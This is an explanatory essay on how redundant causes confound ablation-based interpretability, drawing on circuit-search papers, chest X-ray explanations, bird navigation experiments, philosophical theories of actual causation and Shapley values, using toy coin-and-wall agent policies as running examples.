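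Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a search method on the difference between noising and denoising. They look for a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, and sort its connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, which correspond to the both-cues, either-cue and summing policies. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. The extra computation is roughly that of running the search twice. The two searches have to be equally sensitive, or the method will mistake some ADDER connections for AND or OR connections.

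A single removal can be informative even when nothing changes, if the researcher is comparing specific explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. An explanation that includes only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one that includes only B, so preferring the smallest explanation doesn't decide between them. If A is silenced, the A-only explanation predicts that the output will go off, but B keeps it on. Finding no change therefore counts against the A-only explanation. The error Mueller warns about is treating "no change" as evidence that a component has no role. How to choose a set of interventions that can identify the right explanation is still an open problem in larger networks, where two routes may be redundant in some contexts and not in others.

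Testing the components outside a proposed circuit also helps. In a small example, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports several candidate circuits with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Patching the rest of the network singled out one set of components, but different ways of connecting those components still scored the same. For the either-cue policy, this kind of test would show that the wall route can restore the movement after the coin route has failed, so the coin route can't be the whole circuit.

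### X-rays with more than one sufficient segment

*Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination* (White, Ngan and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example from a network that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. The paper's method, CLEAR Image, generates a healthy version of each X-ray, divides both versions into matching segments, and swaps healthy segments into the original, trying every combination of one to four segments. In one X-ray, swapping segment 4 or segment 11 alone left the probability of disease unchanged. Swapping both lowered it to 0.43, below the 0.5 needed for a diagnosis.

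Replacing a single segment changed the diagnosis to "healthy" in only 17% of the X-rays, so a search limited to single segments would have failed in the other 83%. Another 30% needed two segments, 24% three and 24% four, while the remaining 5% had no solution with four or fewer. Some of those failures may reflect many small contributions instead of redundancy, so White and colleagues tested for overdetermination in the opposite direction. They looked for single diseased segments that were each enough to raise a healthy image's probability of disease above 0.99, and found more than one such segment in 17% of the X-rays.

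CLEAR Image finds these segments by fitting a logistic equation, which converts a total score into a probability between 0 and 1. In one X-ray, the healthy version had a score of −4.9, or a probability of about 0.01. Adding a single diseased segment raised the score by 11.7 to 6.8, and the probability to 0.999. Another segment was also sufficient by itself. A linear equation for the probability can't represent this, because each segment would have to add almost 1 and the two together would give a probability of nearly 2. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a linear equation, so it can't identify overdetermination.

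The 17% figure depends on how well the fitted equation describes the classifier, and on the 0.99 threshold. Two patches of fluid might also be two instances of one cue, like the repeated wall detectors that dropout can produce. White and colleagues' artificial images give a clearer case of different cues. An image counted as diseased if it contained a square and either a triangle or a thin-lined ellipse. When all three were present, the triangle and the ellipse were each sufficient given the square, and CLEAR Image's equation captured this.

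### Birds with two compasses

Biologists met the same problem decades earlier with homing pigeons. They released them far from home and recorded each bird's vanishing bearing, the direction in which it flew out of sight. In 1971 William Keeton reported that bar magnets often disoriented pigeons under overcast skies. Walcott (1980) recounts in *Homing-pigeon vanishing bearings at magnetic anomalies are not altered by bar magnets* that when the sun was visible, magnets only shifted the pigeons' average bearing slightly to the left. An experimenter who worked only on sunny days could have concluded that pigeons hardly use the magnetic field.

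Two more studies in the 1970s used electric coils around the birds' heads and found a similarly large effect under overcast skies. Later results were less consistent. *A magnet attached to the forehead disrupts magnetic compass orientation* (Packmor, Kishkinev and colleagues, 2021) reviews failed replications and effects that varied from year to year. Studies tended to find no effect of magnets when the birds could see the sun or other cues. This would be expected if the cues were redundant, but also if the birds didn't use the magnetic field at all.

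Packmor and colleagues therefore tested reed warblers in cages where they could control the view of the sky. With the magnetic field as their only cue, 17 birds headed on average towards 147°, close to the migration direction of 152° estimated from recoveries of ringed birds. They showed no common direction with magnets on their foreheads. Brass pieces of the same size and weight did not disorient them. The following year, 18 other birds wore magnets throughout. They showed no common direction when a lid hid the sky, but headed towards 146° when they could see the stars.

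The birds could therefore orient with either the stars or usable magnetic information alone, but were lost with neither. Both the either-cue policy and the backup policy would produce these results. Packmor and colleagues did not test the birds with both cues usable, so the results do not show whether the stars make magnetic information unnecessary or cause the birds to stop using it. For pigeons, there is some evidence against a strict backup arrangement. *Magnetic Fields and the Orientation of Homing Pigeons under Sun* reports that reversing a coil's field, when it was as strong as the Earth's, produced a small difference in bearings even in sunshine. If the sun switched off the magnetic compass, the coils should have had no effect.

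A recent experiment produced Keeton's pattern by a different method. In *Homing pigeon navigation relies on superparamagnetic macrophages under overcast conditions*, a team led by Lisowski (2026) used a drug to deplete iron-rich immune cells in pigeons. The treated birds lost their orientation under overcast skies but not when the sun was visible. In Scientific American's *A new study says homing pigeon livers act like compasses*, outside experts doubted that these cells could sense the Earth's weak magnetic field. They also suggested that the drug might have agitated the birds, and that pigeons' motivation may differ on sunny days. The result is consistent with redundant cues, but the treatment may have removed more than one cue.

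Whether a cue is sufficient also depends on the task. Wikelski, Dechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Distant Landmarks Used for Navigation by Homing Pigeons*, released ten pigeons from a plane above thick fog, in sunlight and with the magnetic field undisturbed. When no landmarks were visible, the birds came down within four minutes, only about 0.1 km closer to home. When they could see the Alps, they covered 96% of the distance. The birds had trained from two sites in different directions from the loft, and a bird can't use a compass to work out which site it is above. Wikelski and colleagues also state that magnetic treatments have never affected pigeons' homing performance, which is a much more negative conclusion than that of Packmor and colleagues' review. The two groups may disagree partly about what to measure, since a bird can leave in the wrong direction and still get home.

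### The cost of testing combinations

Only testing every combination of removals is certain to find every redundant set. Each of n components can be intact or removed, so this takes 2ⁿ trials per input. That is 4,096 trials for 12 components and about 1.27 × 10³⁰ for 100.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was Simba, the intermediate answer. Patching all 12 neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer in most cases, but far fewer neurons were often enough. In the *Lion King* example, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the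 third.

Often no single subset of neurons was essential. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the results. Still, the neurons' effects roughly added up, and if the answer changes once their sum passes a threshold, a weaker preference would take fewer neurons to overturn. The subsets are alternative ways to produce the wrong answer, so they don't show that the models had redundant routes to the right one.

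Exhaustive testing covers only the components included in the test. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons by their measured or estimated individual effects, so the selection could have excluded a pair that has an effect only when both members change. The result also depends on how a component is removed. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero lowered a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, but replacing their activations with those from other capital questions made almost no difference. The activations hardly varied between questions, so the neurons supported the answer but apparently carried no information about which city was correct.

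Testing only small combinations takes far fewer trials. For 20 image segments, trying every combination of up to four, as CLEAR Image does, takes 6,195 trials instead of more than a million. Testing all 4,950 pairs among 100 components finds two redundant components but misses a larger set if the behaviour persists until every member is removed.

Greedy searches need even less computation, and Mueller considers them a reasonable compromise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes one that works backwards from the output, testing connections one at a time to find the important ones. Suppose such a search permanently deletes any connection whose removal makes no difference. On the either-cue policy, it might test the coin route first, find no change and delete it. The wall route is now necessary, so the search keeps it and returns the wall-only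 policy. If it tested the wall route first, it would return the coin-only policy. One remedy is to retest the deleted routes with the surviving route switched off.

Ablating random combinations of components is another compromise. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) requires that any set of components containing the important ones reproduce the output, and tests this partly by ablating components by random amounts. If each component is independently switched off half the time, both members of a redundant pair are off in a quarter of trials, but all members of a redundant group of ten are off in only one trial in 1,024. The requirement doesn't give a unique answer for the either-cue policy, because either the coin route or the wall route could count as the important one.

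When many units carry the same feature, a researcher can remove the feature from all of them at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a network in which changing one unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words had almost no effect on the model's predictions. The paper recommends removing the direction in the network's activations that represents the feature across all the units carrying it. This single test replaces ablating many units together. But the researcher has to know the direction, and removing every copy of the wall signal would still leave intact a separate route that uses the coin.

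### Removing a cue and making two cues disagree

Removing one cue also doesn't show what a policy does when the cues conflict, because the remaining cue gives it only one direction to follow. Suppose the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right. One policy might follow the coin and another the wall, while in a third the two signals might cancel out and leave the agent standing still. All three could behave identically whenever one cue was missing, and also throughout training, where the coin and the wall always lay in the same direction. Training never rewarded one way of settling the conflict over another, so the outcome depends on inductive bias and chance. Bird researchers also run conflict experiments, and *Celestial and magnetic cues in experimental conflict* reviews studies in which the magnetic field and the sky indicated different directions. A magnet or coil can itself create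 a conflict if it gives the bird a false direction instead of making the field unusable, so the small shift in pigeons' bearings under the sun might be a compromise between two compasses. A conflict test shows which cue takes priority, but the other cue might still control the behaviour on its own.

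## Which cue caused the action, according to theories of causation?

Suppose we have learned everything we can from the experiments about the either-cue and backup policies. On one occasion each policy sees a coin and a wall, so C = W = 1, and moves right. Which cue made it move? This question is about the actual cause, meaning what caused this particular movement rather than what generally causes such movements. Philosophers have argued about redundant causes for more than fifty years. Most of their theories imply that the coin caused the backup policy's movement. For the either-cue policy, some theories imply that neither cue caused the movement, others that each did, and one that only the two together did.

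### Chains of dependence

Lawyers call the simplest counterfactual theory, the one behind single ablations, the but-for test. Neither cue passes it in either policy.

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, proposed the best-known improvement. It relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, B would have happened" is true if some world where both happen is more similar to ours than any world where A happens without B. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, describes the theory's causal chains as sequences of actual events in which each event counterfactually depends on the one before. On this theory, one event causes another if a chain leads from the first to the second, even if the second does not depend directly on the first.

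The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins who have agreed that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim. The first fires and kills him, and the second holds his fire when he sees her pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on the first assassin's taking aim, because the second would have fired instead. But the death does depend on her bullet being in mid-air, because by then the second assassin has decided not to fire, and the bullet is there only because she took aim. A chain of dependence therefore links the death to her aim but not to his.

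The argument only works if we keep the past as it was until just before the bullet disappears, and then let a small violation of the laws of nature remove it. Lewis excludes backtracking, such as reasoning that if there were no bullet, she must not have aimed, in which case he would have fired.

The backup policy works like the assassin example. When the coin detector fires, it sends one signal that silences the wall detector and another that triggers the movement. Once the wall detector is silent, the movement depends on the second signal, which depends on the coin detector, which depends on the coin. The coin is therefore a cause. Nothing that happened inside the policy depended on the wall, so the wall is not a cause. The chain needs the second signal as a separate event. If the coin detector's firing were the only event between the coin and the movement, the chain would break, because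 without that firing the wall detector would have come on and triggered the movement anyway.

In the either-cue policy, no chain of dependence links either cue to the movement, because wherever we interrupt the coin route, the wall route still produces the movement, and vice versa. Lewis's theory therefore implies that neither cue caused the movement, although the agent would have stayed put if both had been absent. Lewis did not count this against his theory. He thought such symmetric overdetermination was a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgements about it. Setting these cases aside is reasonable when testing a theory against ordinary judgements, but it doesn't help us decide what caused the movement in the either-cue policy.

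### Rocks that arrive late

Some cases of preemption also turned out to be harder than the assassin case. Suppose now that Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, but no chain of dependence connects the two. At every moment of her rock's flight, Billy's rock was also on its way, so the bottle would have broken even if hers had vanished. Philosophers call this late preemption, because nothing stops the backup until the effect has happened.

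A policy could easily start the agent moving at the first signal to reach the movement decision. Suppose both detectors fire and the coin's signal arrives first. If we deleted that signal at any point, the wall's signal would start the movement a moment later, so on Lewis's 1973 theory neither cue caused the movement.

One possible repair is to describe the effect more precisely. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would have broken slightly later, and we could count that as a different event. Similarly, if the either-cue policy adds up the signals from its two detectors before deciding, removing the coin lowers the total, so the exact score depends on the coin even though the action doesn't. Lewis rejected this repair because it produces too many causes. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, but eating dinner was not a cause of the victim's death. In a network, almost any input feature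 that shifts the score slightly would count as a cause of that exact score.

In 1986 Lewis cautiously supported a different repair, which he called quasi-dependence. If Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy isn't there, her rock follows the same path and the shattering depends on her throw. Since the process from throw to shattering is the same in both cases, her throw also counts as a cause in the original case. For our policies, this gives the appealing answer that both cues caused the either-cue policy's movement, but only the coin caused the backup policy's. If we hide the wall, the coin route works as before in both policies, and the movement depends on the coin. If we hide the coin, the either-cue policy's wall route also works as before, but the backup policy's wall detector comes on, which it didn't do originally.

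Quasi-dependence fails when one cause outranks another. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so they advance because of the major. But the sergeant's order may have affected them just as it would have if the major had been silent, so under quasi-dependence it would also count as a cause.

In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) accepted that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails in cases of redundant causation, and replaced his earlier theory. In the new theory, one event influences another if a range of small changes in when or how the first happens would change whether, when or how the second happens. One event causes another if a chain of influence connects them. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

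This theory connects causation with tests in which cues disagree. Suppose an agent goes to the coin's side whenever it sees a coin, and to the wall's side only if it sees no coin. When both are on the right, it goes right. Moving the coin to the left would have made it go left, but moving the wall would not. If these changes are small enough to count under the theory, the coin caused the movement, even though the wall alone would have been enough.

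The theory does worse with the backup policy. If the wall had come into view slightly earlier, before the coin, the agent would have moved slightly earlier, so the wall also influences the movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection about Billy, who could have thrown before Suzy. Lewis has to reply that such changes are too distant from what happened, but he gives no measure of distance that would rule out these changes but allow similar ones to Suzy's throw. If the detectors are equally fast, changing only the cues can't distinguish the either-cue policy from the backup policy.

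### The Halpern–Pearl definitions

Most recent theories use structural equations. A causal model lists some variables and gives an equation for each, which states how its value depends on the others. To find out what an intervention would do, we replace the equation for the changed variable with a fixed value and solve the others again. Let A be the activity of the coin detector, B the activity of the wall detector, and R = 1 if the policy moves right. The equations are then:

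- Either-cue: A = C, B = W, R = max(A, B)
- Backup: A = C, B = W(1 − A), R = max(A, B)

The backup equations are also the standard ones for Suzy and Billy. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and hers doesn't hit.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, used such models to define actual causes in 2001 and updated their definition in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x, and let φ be the outcome, here R = 1. On the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in a model M with background conditions u if it meets three conditions:

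1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set of variables F with actual values f, such that changing X to x′ while freezing F at f would have prevented φ. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, F ← f] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the freezing test from the experiments, except that we may freeze variables only at their actual values.

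By that test, neither cue is a cause by itself, because the either-cue policy still acts when only one cue is removed. Removing both cues stops the action, so the pair is a cause and each cue is part of it.

For the backup policy, removing the coin with B frozen at 0 stopped the movement, so the coin is a cause. Removing the wall leaves A at 1 and the policy keeps moving, so the wall alone isn't a cause. It isn't part of a larger cause either. Stopping the policy requires changing the coin or its detector, and either change is enough once B is frozen, so adding the wall would violate the third condition.

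The two earlier definitions allow us to set other variables to values they did not actually have. If we imagine that there is no wall, the either-cue policy's movement depends on the coin, so the coin is a cause. The same argument makes the wall a cause. For the backup policy, we could try to make the wall a cause by imagining that there is no coin. But these definitions also require the wall to keep producing the movement when we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Returning the wall detector to its actual value of 0 stops the movement, so the wall is not a cause. The 2005 definition strengthened this requirement because, under the 2001 definition, someone who loads a gun that nobody fires could count as a cause of a death from another gun. This change doesn't affect the results for our policies.

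The table lists the causes of the movement among the cues when both are in view.

| Policy | Modified definition | Original and updated definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | Coin | Coin |
| Wall-only | Wall | Wall |
| Either-cue | The pair, but neither cue alone | Coin and wall, each separately |
| Backup | Coin | Coin |
| Both-cues | Coin and wall, each separately | Coin and wall, each separately |

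Halpern sees an advantage in the earlier definitions, which treat each overdetermining factor as a full cause, and another in the modified one, which distinguishes a case where either factor is enough from a case that needs both. He says he knows of no way to prove that one definition is right. The definitions disagree less than they seem to because, as he notes, what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause on the modified definition. On all three definitions, the wall contributed to the either-cue policy's movement but not to the backup policy's.

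The summing policy's probabilities don't determine what caused it to move. Suppose it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below (C + W)/2. When both cues are present and the number is below ½, either cue alone would have been enough, as with the either-cue policy. When the number is above ½, both cues were necessary. But the policy could instead pick one cue at random and move only if that cue is present. The probabilities would be the same for every input, but the cue it picked would be the only cause.

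### The choice of variables

The modified definition distinguishes the either-cue policy from the backup policy only because the model includes their detectors, A and B. Without the detectors, both policies have the equation R = max(C, W), so the pair of cues is the cause in both, and the wall becomes part of a cause in the backup policy. Someone who knows only how the policies behave has only this equation to work with. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock have proposed that a good model should be stable, meaning that adding variables should not overturn its results. By this standard, the model without detectors is too simple for the backup policy.

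Adding variables can change the result for the either-cue policy too. Halpern's example is a forest fire where lightning and a dropped match would each have been enough. If the model includes a variable for "match but no lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause. We can do the same here by defining N = W(1 − C), or "wall but no coin", and writing R = max(C, N). With both cues present, N = 0. If we hold N at 0 and remove the coin, R becomes 0, so the coin is the only cause. With a variable for "coin but no wall" instead, the wall would be the only cause. The policy hasn't changed, but its equations now have the same form as the backup policy's.

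Halpern regards this as a strength of the definition. Including N shows that the modeller cares only whether the movement happened because of the coin. Relying on the modeller's interests may be acceptable for a forest fire, but it would make the answer to our question depend entirely on who is asking. Hitchcock also proposes that the values of different variables should not represent logically related events, which is more helpful here. "Wall but no coin" only describes the two cues, so it shouldn't be a separate variable. The backup policy's wall detector, by contrast, is a separate component that we can record and freeze.

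This rule works well for toy policies with labelled detectors. In a trained network without labels, one could intervene on a pattern of activity that might appear when there is a wall and no coin. The definition of a cause doesn't settle whether that pattern is a real component or merely a by-product of two separate detectors, which is a question about the network.

Which cue counts as a cause also depends on the values the cues can take. When both cues are on the right, the policy that gives priority to the coin's side is an example. If the coin and wall can only be present or absent, the pair is the cause under the modified definition. If the coin can also be on the left, moving it there changes the action, so the coin alone is a cause and the wall is no longer part of one.

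A railway switch is a more awkward case for the freezing test. An engineer flips the switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and many people would say that the flip did not cause the arrival. But if the model has a variable for each track, we can freeze the left track as unused and undo the flip. The train then uses neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause on all three definitions.

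If the wall is a permanent part of the scene, the backup policy has the same structure as the railway case. With W always at 1, B = 1 − A, so the coin only selects which of A and B makes the agent move. Halpern replies that, in the railway case, a train that avoids the left track when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what actually happened, so we can disregard that possibility. But the test that makes the coin a cause also relies on something abnormal, since it needs the wall detector to stay off with a wall in view and no coin. A better reason to treat the coin as a cause is that the agent would not have moved without it if the wall had been missing, but this reason holds only if we treat the wall as something that could have been different.

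Normality is also hard to define for a policy. Philosophers introduced it partly because of cases such as a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as the either-cue policy without its detectors. Yet people don't think the antidote saved anyone. One proposal is to set the other variables to their most normal values, then test whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Coffee normally contains no poison, and without poison the antidote makes no difference. For a CoinRun agent, a wall is normal at the end of a level but out of view for most of it. The coin therefore makes no difference to the either-cue policy if "normal" means normal for the end of a level, but it does if "normal" means normal for most of the level.

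### Sufficient sets and production

Some theories identify causes by what was enough to bring about the effect, without relying on these imagined failures. Legal scholars use the NESS test, on which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. In the either-cue policy, the coin alone is a sufficient set and is necessary to that set, so it is a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the wall. Counting both as causes is probably the most natural answer for that policy.

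The test is less convincing for the backup policy. A wall is sufficient there too, because the policy moves right whenever it sees a wall, with or without a coin. If we apply the test only to the cues, the wall counts as a cause even though the wall's detector never became active. We could exclude the wall by requiring that every step from the wall to the movement actually happened, but then the result again depends on including the detector in the model.

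Structural equations also allow a test of whether a cause produces its effect. We keep the equations but forget enough of what happened that they no longer determine whether the agent moved. We then restore the fact that the coin was present. The coin is a cause if the equations now imply that the agent moved, and if they still do when we fix any of the other variables at their actual values. A further condition excludes factors whose absence would also have produced the effect, but it doesn't change these results.

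For the either-cue policy, we forget both cues and both detectors. Restoring the coin alone is enough to determine that the agent moves, and so is restoring the wall alone, so each cue is a cause. For the backup policy, restoring the coin is again enough. Restoring the wall is not, because with the wall detector fixed at its actual value of 0, the movement depends on whether there is a coin. The test thus gives the same results as quasi-dependence, without requiring us to imagine that the other cue is absent.

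The test also handles the railway switch differently from the Halpern–Pearl definitions. If the train arrives by one track or the other whatever the engineer does, the equations already determine that it arrives, so we can't forget whether it did, and nothing in the model counts as a cause of the arrival. By the same reasoning, the coin is a cause of the backup policy's movement if the wall could have been missing, but not if the wall is permanent. The test therefore makes explicit the assumption about the wall that the railway comparison brought out.

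### Evidence that a cause was preempted

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to how easily the modified definition dismisses some contributors. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Removing Julie's dose would have saved him, so hers is a cause by itself and Jane's is not part of any cause. But if Julie's only alternative had been to give half a lethal dose, saving Bob would also have required Jane to give none, so Jane's dose is part of the cause. It seems strange that Jane's role should depend on what Julie could have done instead.

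The same thing can happen in the earlier agent, whose wall and coin units had weights of 0.9 and 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. If we can remove the wall, it is the only cause. If we can only halve its signal, the score falls to 0.55 and the policy still moves. It stops only if we also remove the coin, so the coin is now part of a cause. An experimenter who hides the wall and one who only dims it would reach different conclusions about what caused the same action.

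Dyrkolbotn's principle is that preemption requires proof. If a factor would make the difference if we changed some of the known causes, we should presume that it was also a cause. To overrule this presumption, we need a variable whose actual value shows that something blocked the factor. That variable must not itself be a cause of the outcome, because otherwise each of two overdetermining causes could serve as evidence that the other was blocked. When Julie and Jane both poison Bob, nothing shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's, so Jane contributed to his death.

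The backup policy passes this test for preemption. Without the coin, the wall would make the difference, but the wall detector's value of 0 shows that the coin blocked the detector, so the detector was not a cause of the movement. In the either-cue policy, the wall detector was active and nothing indicates a blockage, so both cues were causes. If we have only behavioural tests and no recordings from inside either policy, it seems sensible to presume that both cues contributed in both policies. A recording could then show whether one cue blocked the other.

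A drawback of the principle is that it counts even very small contributions as causes. If Jane had given 1% of a lethal dose, she would still be a cause. In the policy with a threshold of 0.5, the coin would be a cause whenever the wall's signal could have been weak enough for the coin to make the difference. Dyrkolbotn accepts this and treats anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause. It then matters how much each cue contributed, but none of these definitions measures that.

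### From toy models to larger ones

Applying these definitions exactly takes a great deal of computation, as exhaustive ablation does. The modified definition requires searching through possible sets of causes and of variables to freeze. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) replace this search with random sampling.

Their main example has the same equations as the backup policy. A bank checks men's credit and rejects everyone else without checking. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't have got her the loan, because she would have failed the credit check. Changing only her credit wouldn't have helped either, because the bank never looked at it. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a check and then change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the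 cause. Her gender corresponds to the coin, her bad credit to the wall, and failing the check to the wall detector.

For each sample, the method picks some candidate causes and some other variables to freeze. It then runs the model once with the candidates at their actual values and once with them changed. A candidate's score reflects how often the outcome stays the same in the first run and changes in the second, across the samples that include that candidate. In a version of the example where the bank follows its rules only some of the time, Alice's gender scored 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Without freezing, gender scored 0.210 and credit 0.240, which is the wrong order.

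With an hour of computing on inexpensive hardware, exact search failed at about 17 variables on a family of test problems, while sampling continued to somewhere between 73 and 145. The paper gives two figures, about 60 and 89, for the number of variables up to which sampling kept a success rate of about 0.85. Urbaniak and colleagues also applied the method to a property valuation model in commercial use, which shows that it can run on a large system, but nobody knows the correct answers there. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare choice of frozen variables reveals.

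The scores also separate causes from non-causes less sharply than the definition does. Suppose we try every combination in the toy policies, with the coin, the wall or both as candidates and the wall detector either frozen or left alone. Each cue is then a candidate in four trials. In the either-cue policy, changing the candidates stops the movement in one of the coin's four trials and one of the wall's. In the backup policy, it does so in three of the coin's and two of the wall's. The scores correctly rank the coin above the wall in the backup policy, but the wall did nothing there and still scores twice as high as either working cue in the either-cue policy. It scores only because those two trials also remove the coin. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, positive scores match Halpern's actual causes, but uniform sampling over these combinations doesn't have that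 property.

The method also needs a causal model. For bank loans or house prices, someone has to build one from data and assumptions, and it may be wrong. This is less of a problem for a trained policy, because its code specifies exactly how each unit's activity depends on the others, and we can intervene on any unit. But even a small vision network has thousands of units, so we would first have to group them into perhaps a hundred variables. If a grouping merged the coin and wall detectors into one variable, the backup policy would look like the either-cue policy again, however many samples we took.

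## Can Shapley values divide the credit between the cues?

Even if both cues caused the either-cue policy's movement, we can still ask how much each contributed. Machine-learning researchers often answer such questions with Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are the cues, and what they earn is the probability of moving right.

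### Adding the cues in every order

Let v(S) be the probability that a policy moves right when only the cues in the set S are present. Start with no cues, add them one at a time, and credit each cue with the change in v when it arrives. A cue's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders of arrival. For cue i among n cues, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

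where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of cues in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the cues in S arrive before i.

When both cues are present (C = W = 1), the either-cue, both-cues and summing policies all give each cue a Shapley value of ½, even though they act differently when only one cue is present. In the either-cue policy, the cue added first makes the policy move and gets a credit of 1, and the other cue changes nothing. Each cue comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages ½. In the both-cues policy, the cue added second gets all the credit, so each again averages ½. In the summing policy, each cue adds ½ in either order.

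With two cues, a cue's Shapley value is its average credit over the two orders in which the cues can arrive. Its credit is the effect of adding it to an empty scene if it arrives first, and the effect lost by removing it when both cues are present if it arrives last. For each cue, these effects are 1 and 0 in the either-cue policy, 0 and 1 in the both-cues policy, and ½ and ½ in the summing policy, so the average is always ½.

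The difference between the two effects recovers what the average loses. This difference is the pairwise interaction:

I = v({C, W}) − v({C}) − v({W}) + v(∅)

The interaction between the cues is −1 for the either-cue policy, because their effects overlap completely, and +1 for the both-cues policy, because neither cue does anything alone. It is 0 for the summing policy. Each cue's Shapley value equals its effect alone plus half of the interaction.

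| Policy | Coin's effect alone | Wall's effect alone | Interaction | Coin's share | Wall's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wall-only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either-cue | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | −1 | ½ | ½ |
| Both-cues | 0 | 0 | +1 | ½ | ½ |
| Summing | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ |

The two shares and the interaction determine a policy's behaviour on all four inputs, provided we know that it stays put when it sees neither cue. They contain no further information, so they can't distinguish the either-cue policy from the backup policy, which produces the same outputs. Treating the detectors as players and silencing them wouldn't help, since the backup policy's wall detector takes over when the coin detector is silent.

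Shapley values detect some redundancy that single tests miss. In the policy that needs at least two of three cues, the movement always starts when the second cue is added, whichever cue that is, so each cue gets ⅓ of the credit.

The shares also depend on which output we measure. In the linear model whose wall signal was three times as strong as the coin's, the Shapley values for the score are 0.1 for the coin and 0.9 for the wall, with no interaction. If the agent moves whenever the score passes 0.5, the shares for the action are 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.05, either cue alone is enough and the shares are ½ and ½. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so "the wall contributed 90%" and "the cues contributed equally" can both be correct.

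### What the axioms require

Shapley values are popular partly because no other division satisfies a short list of axioms. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the usual four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total gain.
- Dummy: a player that never changes v gets nothing.
- Symmetry: players that make the same difference to every group get equal shares.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

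Each cue gets a Shapley value of ½ under the either-cue, both-cues and summing policies, even though these policies combine the cues differently. This follows from the efficiency and symmetry axioms alone, because the total gain is 1 and the cues are interchangeable.

The summing policy's probabilities are exactly the average of those of the either-cue and both-cues policies, so by additivity its shares and its interaction are also the averages of theirs. The interactions of −1 and +1 therefore average to 0. Averaging over policies can thus hide redundancy in some of them and joint dependence in others.

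Without symmetry, we could divide the credit in other ways, such as by always adding the coin first. The coin would then get all the credit in the either-cue policy and none in the both-cues policy. Adding the wall first would reverse both results. Some researchers have proposed restricting the order when one feature causes another, so that the cause is always added before its effect. In CoinRun, however, the level generator places both the coin and the wall, and neither causes the other, so causation gives no reason to prefer either order.

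### What it means for a feature to be missing

A "missing" coin or wall can be one that isn't there, but a person always has an age and a blood pressure. Most methods therefore treat a missing feature as unknown and average the model's output over its possible values. The methods differ in which values they use, and the difference matters most when features are correlated.

Let f be the policy's probability of moving right, and suppose that in training C always equals W and each value occurs half the time. One option is the conditional value function,

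v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

which averages over the inputs that match the known features. With no information, every policy moves right half the time, so v(∅) = ½. Once we know that there is a coin, we also know that there is a wall, so v({C}) = 1. For the same reason v({W}) = 1, and v({C, W}) = 1 as well. Each cue has a Shapley value of ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼.

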